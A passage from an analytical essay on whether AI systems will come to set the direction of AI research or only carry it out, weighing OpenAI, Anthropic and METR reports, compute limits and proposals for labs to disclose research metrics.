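Both forecasts assume that AI will eventually direct research as well as carry it out. Leading companies say that people still direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text they produced. That share is weak evidence of who decides, because even an important decision takes few words. Agents also needed help with execution. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

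Anthropic gave a similar account in June, saying that its models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but were much weaker at choosing goals. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 had expected roughly this division of labour, with automation over the next five years coming mainly in engineering work such as coding and debugging.

One view is that judgment will stay the bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and limit future progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose that half the cost of training a model depends on methods that AI can improve and half on methods that need human insight. If AI cuts the first half to a hundredth of what it was, the total cost falls only to 50.5% of the original, which is less than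 a twofold gain. They also think AI could speed up work that can be clearly scored without getting much better at "vision" or "taste". Anthropic says more compute and data may not be able to produce the judgment of a great researcher. AI might then need a new architecture to progress further, though the company considers such a stall unlikely.

Anthropic holds that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good taste. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI already does much of this work. People would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work, and each person would steer far more research than before. The NanoGPT speedrun gives this view some support, since most of its speedup came from fairly obvious ideas.

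These positions are compatible up to a point. Suppose that setting directions takes 5% of the work and AI makes the other 95% instant. Each person could then direct 20 times as much research. They could direct more than that only by spending less time on each decision, which might make their decisions worse. The experiments would also need 20 times as much compute. The lab at the start of this section would see no additional improvements, because its chips were already busy. Anthropic's argument therefore works best while compute keeps growing or researchers can find experiments that need less of it. The apple-picking model suggests a further limit, because agents that cannot reach deeper ideas eventually use up the easier ones.

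There is some evidence that progress has already sped up while people still set the direction. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, November 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, which had studied internal data and interviewed staff, believed that help from AI accounted for much of the increase. This fits Anthropic's claim that AI can speed up research without having good taste. But choosing a direction matters least in well-specified tasks, so this estimate might miss a bottleneck in judgment.

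Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. More regular disclosure could help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that labs report what share of AI research is done by AI and how they allocate compute. Compute figures would help settle whether the condition for self-sustaining progress holds, since it depends on how compute is split between experiments and AI researchers.

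Companies could also report how many experiments they run and what share lead to an improvement they keep. OpenAI has reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, although its compute had also grown. If that share falls as the number of experiments rises, judgment is probably not keeping up with execution. The comparison would have to account for the size of the improvements and how hard the problems have become, because even a lab with excellent taste could succeed less often as it runs out of easy ideas.
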